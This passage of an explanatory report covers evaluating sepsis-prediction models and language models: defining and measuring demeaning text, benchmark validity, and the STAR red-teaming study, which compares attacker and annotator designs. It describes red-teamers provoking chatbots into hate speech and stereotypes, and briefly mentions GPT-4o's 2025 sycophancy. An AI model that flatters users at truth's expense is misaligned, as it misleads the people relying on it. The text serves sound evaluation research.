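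The decision to put a nurse between the model and the doctor had the largest effect on daily work, and it came from clinicians who had seen the previous system fail. They did not need an anthropologist to tell them about alarm fatigue at their own hospital. If the physicians on the team already felt as Elish's interviewee did, they also did not need to be told to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" with doctors. An outsider's interviews may still have strengthened the case for such choices in meetings, but no source records this happening.

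The fieldwork was also small. The team estimated that staff had spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting students and trainees. Elish spent 35 hours on interviews and observation, equal to less than half of one per cent of that total, though this leaves out her analysis time. Neither she nor the later interviewers from Duke seem to have spoken to patients about the tool. Afterwards, Sendak wanted to make such studies standard practice.

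### The comparison with Epic's model

Epic Systems, whose software holds Duke's medical records, supplies hospitals with its own sepsis model. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of these cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. For every 1,000 patients, staff would have received alerts for roughly 180, of whom 22 had sepsis, and no alerts for another 44 who had it.

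Comparing these numbers with Duke's can't show whether local fieldwork makes for a better tool, because the two projects differed in other ways. The Michigan test covered patients throughout the hospital and Duke's covered the emergency department, the researchers defined sepsis differently, and Duke trained its model on its own patients. Fieldwork is also unlikely to explain any gap in accuracy, because Elish studied how people received the tool and had no part in choosing its data or inputs. To isolate the effect of fieldwork, researchers would have to introduce the same model in a number of hospitals, send ethnographers to a random half, and compare the care that patients received.

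Wong and colleagues also measured the Epic model's predictions, not its effect on treatment. A contributor to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* complained that journalists who covered reports of the model's failure had ignored hospitals where it had helped. The model may have helped at some hospitals, since a mediocre score that nurses act on may do more good than an excellent one that everyone dismisses, but it would still not help patients for whom it never raised an alert.

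University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a proprietary model predicted sepsis no better than chance when it could use only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model seems to have relied on orders that doctors placed because they already suspected sepsis. The doctor at Duke who made the bet about blood cultures had described the same kind of fault five years earlier, though nobody has shown that Sepsis Watch relies on such orders to the same degree.

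### Did patients do better?

William Ratliff, a manager on the Duke project, told a conference that staff had completed the treatment bundle for an average of 28% of sepsis patients from 2016 until the autumn of 2018, and for 63% in the next two quarters, according to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*. Because the first average reaches back to 2016, any improvement before the launch would look like an effect of the tool. By a simpler measure, which counted only antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, Duke was already at 51% from March to August 2018.

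HIMSS, an organisation that rates hospitals' use of electronic records, credits Sepsis Watch with cutting Duke's sepsis mortality rate by 31%. However, a mortality rate can fall even if the number of deaths stays the same, because doctors recognise more cases. Suppose that nine of every 100 sepsis patients die, and that the nurses' calls lead doctors to test more people and find 45 milder cases, none of them fatal. The rate falls by 31%, to nine in 145, but the same number of patients die. Nothing suggests that this happened at Duke, but ruling it out would require a count of deaths among all emergency patients, or a comparison group.

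The registered trial had no concurrent control group. According to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, it enrolled 32,003 patients, all at one hospital and all with the tool in use, so the researchers could compare them only with earlier patients. The team considered randomising patients but decided against it, partly because the same few trained nurses would have looked after both groups and used their new habits with the control patients too. Results were expected in 2021, according to Hao's article, but the team does not appear to have published them.

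Even if patients clearly did better, the reason would be uncertain. According to Royer's 2020 summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether patients benefited from the app's warnings or from the nurses' calls, which kept reminding doctors about sepsis. The interviews give the second explanation some support. One doctor described working as if the Sepsis Watch nurses were looking down from upstairs, and others paid closer attention to a patient after a call even when they did not believe the score. If the reminders accounted for most of the benefit, a hospital could get much of it by having a nurse call doctors based on a far simpler model.

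Other sepsis tools have better evidence on outcomes, though not from randomised trials either. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* found that, after two emergency departments introduced a different model, bundle completion rose by 5 percentage points and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the cases where nurses said they had passed the warning on to a doctor or other prescriber, which was about 55% of them. The model's benefit there seems to have depended on staff talking to each other, as it may have at Duke. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, another system, TREWS, caught more than 80% of sepsis cases among 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and it shows clinicians the reasons for each warning.

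Epic has since updated its model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. That version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a model that always ranks patients with sepsis above those without it scores 1. The old version scored 0.63 in Michigan. The new one still produced many false alarms, and the researchers advise each hospital to test it on its own patients and find a way to silence unnecessary alerts.

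Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019, and other researchers later tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes its strong results across several sites as rare for such models. Speaking to Hao, Elish had warned against developing a tool in one place and rolling it out elsewhere. The Summa test addresses part of that concern, since the predictions held up on Summa's patients. A hospital that adopts the model will still have to find nurses to make the calls and persuade its doctors to take them.

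## Defining demeaning text before measuring it

Before anyone at Duke could count cases of sepsis, clinicians had to decide which patients had it. A company that wants to know how often its language model demeans people faces a similar task, but has no laboratory test to help. An evaluator can easily count the outputs that contain a phone number, but to count those that demean a social group, she must first decide what "demeaning" means, and reasonable people will disagree. If the model calls a disabled employee "inspirational" for coming to work, some readers will see a compliment and others an insult.

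Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test of it, without first defining the idea precisely. Two of their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Both benchmarks start from a general definition of a stereotype and leave the details to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Workers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, so the resulting score can mix the two views.

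Interviews with people who do this work suggest some reasons for the haste. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate language systems, most of them at large companies. Seven complained that public tests did not clearly define what they measured or tie it to any theory. But several said their employers gave them little incentive to measure such harms, and some built their own tests because they had no time to look for existing ones. One employer wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing. People under this kind of pressure can easily come to think that writing a definition would delay their work.

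The evidence for that explanation is indirect, since the interviews were about why people do not use public tests. The sample was probably also skewed towards people who had struggled with those tests. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 potential participants and got one interview that way.

### From an idea to a number

Political scientists have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier published a four-level framework for doing so, and Wallach and colleagues adapted it to generative AI.

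| Level | What it is | For demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by an idea | Every view of what demeans any social group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that says which observable things count | A list of linguistic patterns, applied to chosen groups |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures and materials that produce the numbers | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up |
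| Measurements | The numbers | A count for each output |

The step from the first level to the second is called systematization. Wallach and colleagues first choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take a definition from earlier research, which covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still apply this definition differently, so the next step is to find features that a reader can point to in the text. Research in sociolinguistics, anthropology and social psychology suggests several, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals.

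Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in an output. If n₁ is the count for the first pattern, n₂ for the second, and so on up to K patterns, the score of one output is:

score = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

An output that compares older workers to sheep twice and to a disease once would score 3. Scoring every occurrence as equally bad is also part of the definition, and it is open to dispute.

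The patterns come from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), a paper by linguists and computer scientists at Microsoft. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated the words of a remark from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but its purpose is a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes the salt. The paper classifies outputs by purpose, which an annotator can judge from the text. Measuring effects on readers would often require studying them. The paper lists 20 demeaning patterns in four families: stigmatising a group, treating it as alien, reducing it to one feature, and dehumanising it. Flattery can also reduce a group to one feature, as when a text calls it "so brave in the face of so much adversity".

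The same sentence can get different labels under different definitions. FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses with human annotations, uses a definition that covers text about individuals whom a reader might assume to belong to a group. "Sally is terrible at math" therefore counts as stereotyping, though to a lesser extent than the same remark about women. Corvi and colleagues do not count it, because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's math ability with her being a woman, or even establishes that she is one. They do count a sentence in which a man compares women to Ferraris that he can admire but never get, which they find both stereotyping and demeaning, while FairPrism does not flag it. Corvi and colleagues expect annotators to disagree less when they have specific patterns to look for, but report no experiment testing this.

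Operationalization turns the definition into a procedure, and the evaluators decide early on who will annotate the text. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, and members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them. Crowdworkers probably cost least but may need more training. The choice can change the results. In STAR, a Google DeepMind study, annotators from different demographic groups disagreed about the same outputs. The evaluators then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run pilot studies to find ambiguities. They could instead train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find the patterns.

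Wallach and colleagues want to separate the definition of demeaning text from the procedure for measuring it, so that more people can debate the definition. A disability organisation could read a list of 20 patterns and object to one, but the assumption behind that pattern would be much harder to spot in a classifier's code.

To apply the procedure, the company also needs outputs to score. It should sample from typical use if it wants to know what a typical user will see, but outputs from people trying to provoke the model may be more useful for building a filter. Before release, the company has no typical use to sample. Replaying conversations from an older product is a poor substitute, because what users type depends on what the system has just told them. Evaluators increasingly simulate users, but they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

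### The same 100 outputs under two definitions

Suppose a company has built an assistant that helps managers write staff appraisals, and plans to release it if no more than 5% of its outputs demean women, people over 40 or people with disabilities. Evaluators collect 100 outputs from simulated use, and the annotators agree completely about what each one contains. One team counts only open hostility as demeaning, while another also counts text that belittles a group in a friendly tone.

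| Content of the output | Outputs | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a group, or compares it to an animal, object or disease | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| Praises disabled staff as brave for doing ordinary work | 6 | – | Counts |
| Recommends treating staff over 40 like children | 3 | – | Counts |
| Insults a named employee without referring to a group | 4 | – | – |
| None of these | 84 | – | – |
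| **Harm rate** | 100 | **3%** | **12%** |
| **Decision** | | **Release** | **Hold back** |

Both teams counted correctly, and both columns describe the same model. If the company counted text that demeans individuals, as FairPrism does, the four insults to named employees could bring the rate to 16%.

Testing more outputs would make the estimated rate more precise, but it would not settle the two teams' disagreement about whether praise can demean. With three demeaning outputs in 100 under the narrow definition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the company cannot yet be confident that it has met its own limit. A sample of 10,000 would narrow that range to within a fraction of a percentage point of the estimate.

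The broad definition suits this product better, because an employee whose appraisal calls her brave instead of competent may miss a promotion. The narrow definition might be enough for a filter that removes abuse from a public forum. The 5% limit also needs a justification. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed described getting a score from a test and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?"

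### Seven lenses

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Evaluators cannot establish it for demeaning text by checking scores against the right answers, because no agreed answers exist. They also cannot establish it for a concept used with several meanings at once, because a test could be valid for one meaning and invalid for another. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing.

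Once there is a definition, measurement theory offers seven kinds of evidence, or "lenses". An evaluator could put these questions to the appraisal test:

| Lens | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable to a colleague, or to a member of one of the groups? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the most important forms of demeaning text, and do the guidelines follow it? |
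| Convergent validity | Does a classifier trained to find the same patterns give similar scores? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from those of a tool that detects only hostile or negative text? |
| Predictive validity | Can the scores predict whether the manager's prompt mentioned one of the groups? |
| Hypothesis validity | Users often complain about demeaning text, so do the outputs that score high draw more complaints? |
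| Consequential validity | Whom do the definition, the annotation work and the use of the scores help or hurt? |

Evaluators check three parts of content validity: whether people dispute the concept, whether the patterns capture it and nothing else, and whether the scores combine correctly. A disabled reviewer might notice that the narrow definition leaves out "inspirational". An auditor might find that a bug has dropped one pattern from the total.

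Convergent validity is harder to interpret. If a classifier and the annotators use the same definition but disagree, at least one of them is applying it badly. If they use different definitions, as the two teams did, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the procedures or both.

The six outputs that praise disabled staff are a good test of discriminant validity. Their tone is cheerful, so a tool that detects negative language won't flag them. If the broad team's scores closely match the tool's, the team's annotators are probably overlooking friendly condescension. Some overlap is normal because demeaning text is often also hostile.

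There are no user complaints before launch, so the company could test that hypothesis only in a trial or on an earlier product. Consequential validity covers effects that the evaluators may not have wanted. For example, a filter built from the broad definition might block a disabled employee from getting help describing her own experience. Naming three groups also gives every other group a lower priority, and the annotators have to read distressing text all day.

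None of the lenses has a set threshold for passing, and Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. They recommend stronger evidence where more is at stake. Evaluators also have to check validity again when they use a test in a new setting.

### Audits of benchmarks

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues applied measurement theory to four fairness benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured. The study covered too few benchmarks to show how common this problem was.

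In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, selected the final 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

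Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Tests of alignment often lacked one because they measure qualities such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

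These figures also depend on human judgement. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and the pairs of reviewers reached only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. A contested definition is not necessarily a bad one, as the broad definition of demeaning text shows. Bean and colleagues advise designers to state a definition anyway, say what it excludes and measure its components separately. The appraisal company could follow that advice by publishing the counts for hostility, praise and condescension alongside any total, so that readers could apply their own definition.

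*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review in support of a harsher verdict, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". That description does not fit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and the benchmark that Bean and colleagues examine most closely. They find it generally valid for measuring how well models solve such problems, but less valid when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. People can often still use a poorly supported benchmark if they make a narrower claim about what it measures.

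Safety benchmarks have the same weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers about 210 of them and finds that 79 explicitly tie their definitions or proxy measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. It also finds that 143 test single exchanges, so they would miss contempt that builds over a long conversation.

These reviews describe how researchers build tests, but do not show how much the researchers' choices change the scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks that draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, split each into its prompts and its scorer (the judging model with its instructions and threshold), and combined every set of prompts with every scorer. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, so all the scorers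 judged the same answers.

On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The two scorers also use different judge models, so their definitions cannot explain all of the gap. But three other scorers share a judge model, GPT-4o mini, and their rates still ranged from 29% to 45%. A company with a limit of 40% unsafe answers would have passed or failed depending on which of the three it used.

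The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places when the test changed. Models in the middle moved more, and one that its developers had adapted for finance shifted by nine places in a ranking of 13. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, the category closest to demeaning text. The study used small open models, so the results may differ for the strongest commercial ones.

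*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the four-level framework, tested 56 benchmarks on 53 models, this time including commercial ones. It compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. For safety concepts, the rankings often agreed only weakly. The benchmarks may still be good, since two tests can capture different but legitimate meanings of the same word.

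The rankings from one bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks, so a developer could improve a model's bias score by making it better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

### Objections

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation, including that existing tests work well enough and everyone uses them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results answer this objection better than anything in the 2025 paper, because tests that give 12% and 97% for the same answers cannot both be good enough for the same decision.

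Developers already validate their tests against labelled data, but this doesn't check the definition behind the labels. Suppose the appraisal company trains a classifier that agrees with its annotators 95% of the time. If the annotators used the narrow definition, the classifier has learned to ignore condescension, and the high agreement shows only that it reproduces their labels well.

The time and money the framework requires are a more serious problem. Wallach and colleagues reply that developers without the time or budget for social scientists can use the framework without consulting any, though they advise consulting them when the stakes are high. Skipping the consultation saves time and money but gives up much of the framework's claimed benefit of letting more people into the argument. They concede that adoption would take a lot of work and point to earlier successes in computing, such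 as IBM's separation of a computer's logical structure from its physical construction in the 1960s. That precedent is little help in judging how much time and money the framework would take, and they do not estimate how many weeks a definition adds to a project or how often it changes a release decision.

Some of the cost would arise anyway, because the appraisal company pays annotators to read 100 outputs under either definition. If it settles the definition first, it also avoids paying them again after an argument about the results. But according to Harvey and colleagues, a test that fits one product closely is likely to be harder to adapt to others. A company with many products may therefore have to repeat part of the work for each, though a documented definition gives it a place to start.

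A company can also misuse the framework. Once managers know that one definition gives 3% and the other 12%, they can choose the one that permits release. This would be harder if they had to settle on the definition and the limit before seeing any scores, and publish both. Even then, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge, better measurements do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

The most basic limit is that a valid test measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. If the appraisal assistant compared migrants to a disease, the output would score zero, because migrants are not among the three groups. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, so there was no test whose validity could be checked.

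Outsiders who read the definition may notice a missing group or pattern, but a list can also limit the harms they imagine, as Shelby and colleagues warned about their own list. To find a kind of harm that the definition doesn't cover, evaluators have to watch people use the system or ask some of them to try to make it fail.

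## Choosing who attacks and who judges in a Google DeepMind red-teaming study

A company that asks people to make its language model fail has to decide who will attack the model and who will judge whether the attacks worked. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming method that treats both decisions as part of the measurement. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried it on a proprietary chatbot in January 2024.

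According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games, and computer security specialists later took up the practice. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes four steps that red-teaming generative AI usually involves. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results to improve the model. The invitation can be very open. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from several companies.

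Open invitations to attack a model tend to produce uneven coverage. People try attacks they already know or that work easily, especially if the organisers reward obvious successes. A thousand attacks may include several hundred versions of one idea and nothing about, for example, disabled people. Recruiting more attackers does not help much if they think of the same things.

Judging can also go wrong, because raters often disagree and organisers often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose three randomly chosen raters judge each conversation, one rater in ten is Black, and only Black raters recognise a certain remark as an insult. A majority will flag the remark in fewer than 3% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028), and the organisers will conclude it is harmless.

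### Random instructions

STAR replaces the open invitation with instructions that software fills in at random. They specify up to five parameters:

- the rule that the chatbot should break, taken from a content policy
- how hard to push the chatbot (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red teamer chooses before starting
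- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes

One red teamer might have to pose as someone looking for entertainment, push gently, and steer a conversation about cooking towards stereotypes of Hispanic women. The 15 possible targets were four racial groups, three genders, and eight combinations of race with male or female. With two rules and three levels of pushing, these already make 90 combinations, and few people would work through them all unprompted.

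Random assignment also lets researchers later compare failure rates across groups or levels without collecting new conversations. They still need enough conversations for each combination they want to compare, so every parameter that might interact with another increases the number needed.

The 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each. Coverage of the groups was fairly even, except that the organisers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted.

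### Matched annotators and an arbitrator

The 286 people who judged the conversations included some of the attackers. Medical professionals rated conversations on medical subjects, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues counted lived experience as expertise and normally chose "in-group annotators", who belonged to the group under attack.

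Two annotators rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule in each conversation, choosing definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not, and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added another rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

A case therefore goes to arbitration if one annotator answers "definitely" and the other "probably not". Annotators who answer "probably" and "probably not" also disagree about whether the chatbot broke the rule, but their case does not go to arbitration.

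The written reasons showed where the rules were unclear. People disagreed about whether bull riding is a "dangerous" activity and whether a fictional story about prejudice "promotes" it. One annotator defended a remark about how many Hispanic people are Catholic by saying it was true. Most arbitrators weighed both annotators' arguments and agreed partly with each. A company could use such reasons to rewrite a vague rule. But Weidinger and colleagues assessed the quality of the reasoning by reading it, and they did not test whether arbitration gives better ratings than averaging the first two ratings.

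They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they rate at random. STAR's annotators scored 0.50, so they disagreed half as much as they would have by chance. They disagreed partly because they read the instructions differently, and a more precise definition of harm could reduce that part of the disagreement.

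### What matching changed

To find out whether matching mattered, the researchers gave some conversations to out-group annotators, who did not belong to the group under attack. The table shows how often each kind of annotator judged that a rule was definitely or probably broken. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of annotator did not really differ.

| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
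|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The paper's figures for the two rules combined are inconsistent. The text reports 45% for in-group annotators and 30% for out-group annotators, but the table lists 39% for out-group annotators. Neither out-group figure fits the separate results, because the out-group rate was 41% for each rule and should therefore be 41% for both combined. The separate results are safer to rely on, and they show a moderate difference between the groups for hate speech and no clear difference for stereotypes. Only 17% of these conversations had both in-group and out-group annotators, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

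In-group annotators also seemed more likely than out-group annotators to flag flattering stereotypes and indirect references to their group. Out-group annotators appeared more likely to flag a chatbot that did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse one that had added a disclaimer.

Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. Members of a group carried out half of the attacks on it, because Weidinger and colleagues expected them to know the insults and clichés that a malicious user would try. These in-group attackers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of cases, compared with 29% for outsiders. When breaking any rule counted as success, the figures were 41% and 35%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, success rates don't measure whether the in-group attacks were more realistic,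 which was part of the reason for matching.

The random instructions also revealed a pattern that separate tests of race and gender would have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the results better than one that treated them separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The chatbot stereotyped some groups of non-White women more than it did White men. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, so it justifies a follow-up test but is weak evidence about any particular group.

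### What users had complained about

The paper's most important result is that none of the three red-teaming datasets it examined fully overlapped with a set of flagged conversations that nobody had designed as attacks. Weidinger and colleagues compared data from STAR, Anthropic's exercise, and the DEF CON contest with conversations from 2023 that users of a proprietary chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly. Software placed similar conversations near each other on a map and sorted them into 20 clusters, which reviewers labelled by theme.

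| Theme | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 52 | 20 | 16 |
| Software and image analysis | 426 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Refusals and AI training | 347 | 35 | 128 | 682 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 1,013 | 140 | 45 |
| Racism | 54 | 645 | 75 | 80 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 39 | 797 | 35 |
| **All conversations, including other themes** | **3,165** | **3,976** | **3,767** | **3,883** |

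Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the flagged conversations but only about 1% of those in STAR. This is partly because STAR's red teamers were asked to elicit hate speech, stereotypes and other rule-breaking. But advice was also rare in the more open exercises, where it was the theme of only 36 of 7,650 conversations.

Attackers look for things that a chatbot is forbidden to say, so they would have no reason to ask it whether to leave a job. But a user who does ask can get terrible advice that breaks no rule.

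User complaints also miss some harms. Somebody who gets help with a crime will not report it, which may be why only 13 flagged conversations fell into the cluster on malicious acts. Users may also overlook a stereotype about other people, or bad advice that pleases them. The clusters show what people talked about, not how much harm resulted, and 13 conversations about malicious acts could matter more than 400 about software. Differences in writing style between attackers and ordinary users may also have increased the distance between the datasets on the map. Even so, a gap of 30% to 1% is too large to ignore. A company that relies on red teaming alone will know little about the failures its users report most, so it also has to study those users, as Anthropic later did when it interviewed 81,000 of them.

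*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute tested them with prepared prompts, red teamers, and people who used them for ordinary tasks. NIST (2025) published example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the prepared prompts, 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in ordinary use.

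An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. Annotators rated its red-teaming and ordinary conversations about equally, at 3.75 and 3.58. The higher score for ordinary use came from the users' questionnaires, where it scored 5.00. Annotators who only read the transcripts would have missed part of the users' dissatisfaction.

### Reassurance

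Gillespie and colleagues point out that red teaming also reassures the public, governments and investors. Companies cite it as proof of responsibility, but some critics call it "security theater", and outsiders rarely know what the testers looked for or whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

Some of this criticism applies to STAR. The paper does not name the chatbot or disclose the full rules, and it reports no changes to the chatbot as a result. But STAR's instructions record what the red teamers had to look for, so a regulator could see that age, religion and disability were not among the assigned targets.

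Such a record matters because instructions strongly influence an exercise's results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then varied an AI attacker's instructions in simulations. The instructions accounted for nearly as much of the variation in attack success as the choice of target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms not included in its instructions.

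A falling success rate is not very reassuring either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many comparisons of these rates are unsound because the exercises measured different things or measured them badly. If a company reports 20% one year and 10% the next, the model may be safer, or the second group of attackers may have had a harder task.

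### Strain on testers

Red teamers have to play the attacker and help produce disturbing material, whereas content moderators review material that other people have made. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that playing the attacker carries its own risks, including guilt and intrusive thoughts. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual learner, even though they knew she was not real. They propose borrowing safeguards from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and others.

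The strain may be worse for people who prompt a model for stereotypes about their own group. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul to do this. Many employers and others look down on people from these universities. In 45 minutes, the participants' distress rose sharply and their regard for their group fell, while their individual self-esteem held steady. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so red-teaming without such screening might have worse effects.

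Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others. Gillespie and colleagues worry that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. The Korean participants' enthusiasm partly eases that worry, but it doesn't justify leaving out the safeguards.

STAR allowed its participants to rest or opt out, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. About a third of them listed anxiety in answer to a question about disabilities, but the paper reports no measure of how the work affected anyone.

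If members of a group are no better than others at making a chatbot fail, as STAR's result for matched attackers suggests, organisers could reduce the burden on the group by asking its members only to judge and leaving the attacks to others. But in the Korean study, one participant built an attack that an outsider might never have thought of, although the study had no outsiders for comparison. He was a private tutor who had struggled to find work in a district where parents wanted graduates of prestigious universities, and he based the attack on such a parent.

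### Identity as a proxy for expertise

A person's racial label only roughly indicates what they know. "Asian" covers both Korean Americans and Pakistani Americans, who may have heard quite different insults. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in their harm ratings, or about 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between prompts, which annotators' traits could not explain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also warns against inferring an individual's values from a pattern in their group.

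Matching does not always make judgements stricter either. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate 6,822 synthetic social media posts. In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and out-group annotators generally saw more harm. Out-group annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ones to posts about Asians. The raters were judging posts rather than a chatbot's compliance with a rule, which may explain some of the difference from STAR. Matching changes the results, but a company cannot assume it will make a test more sensitive.

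Weidinger and colleagues also have an argument for matching annotators to the target that does not depend on accuracy. They think the people a remark targets have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive, and statistics about variation in ratings do not refute that. But two annotators who share the target's race and gender cannot speak for everyone of that race and gender, and they had no part in writing the rules they applied.

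### Red teaming in 2025 and 2026

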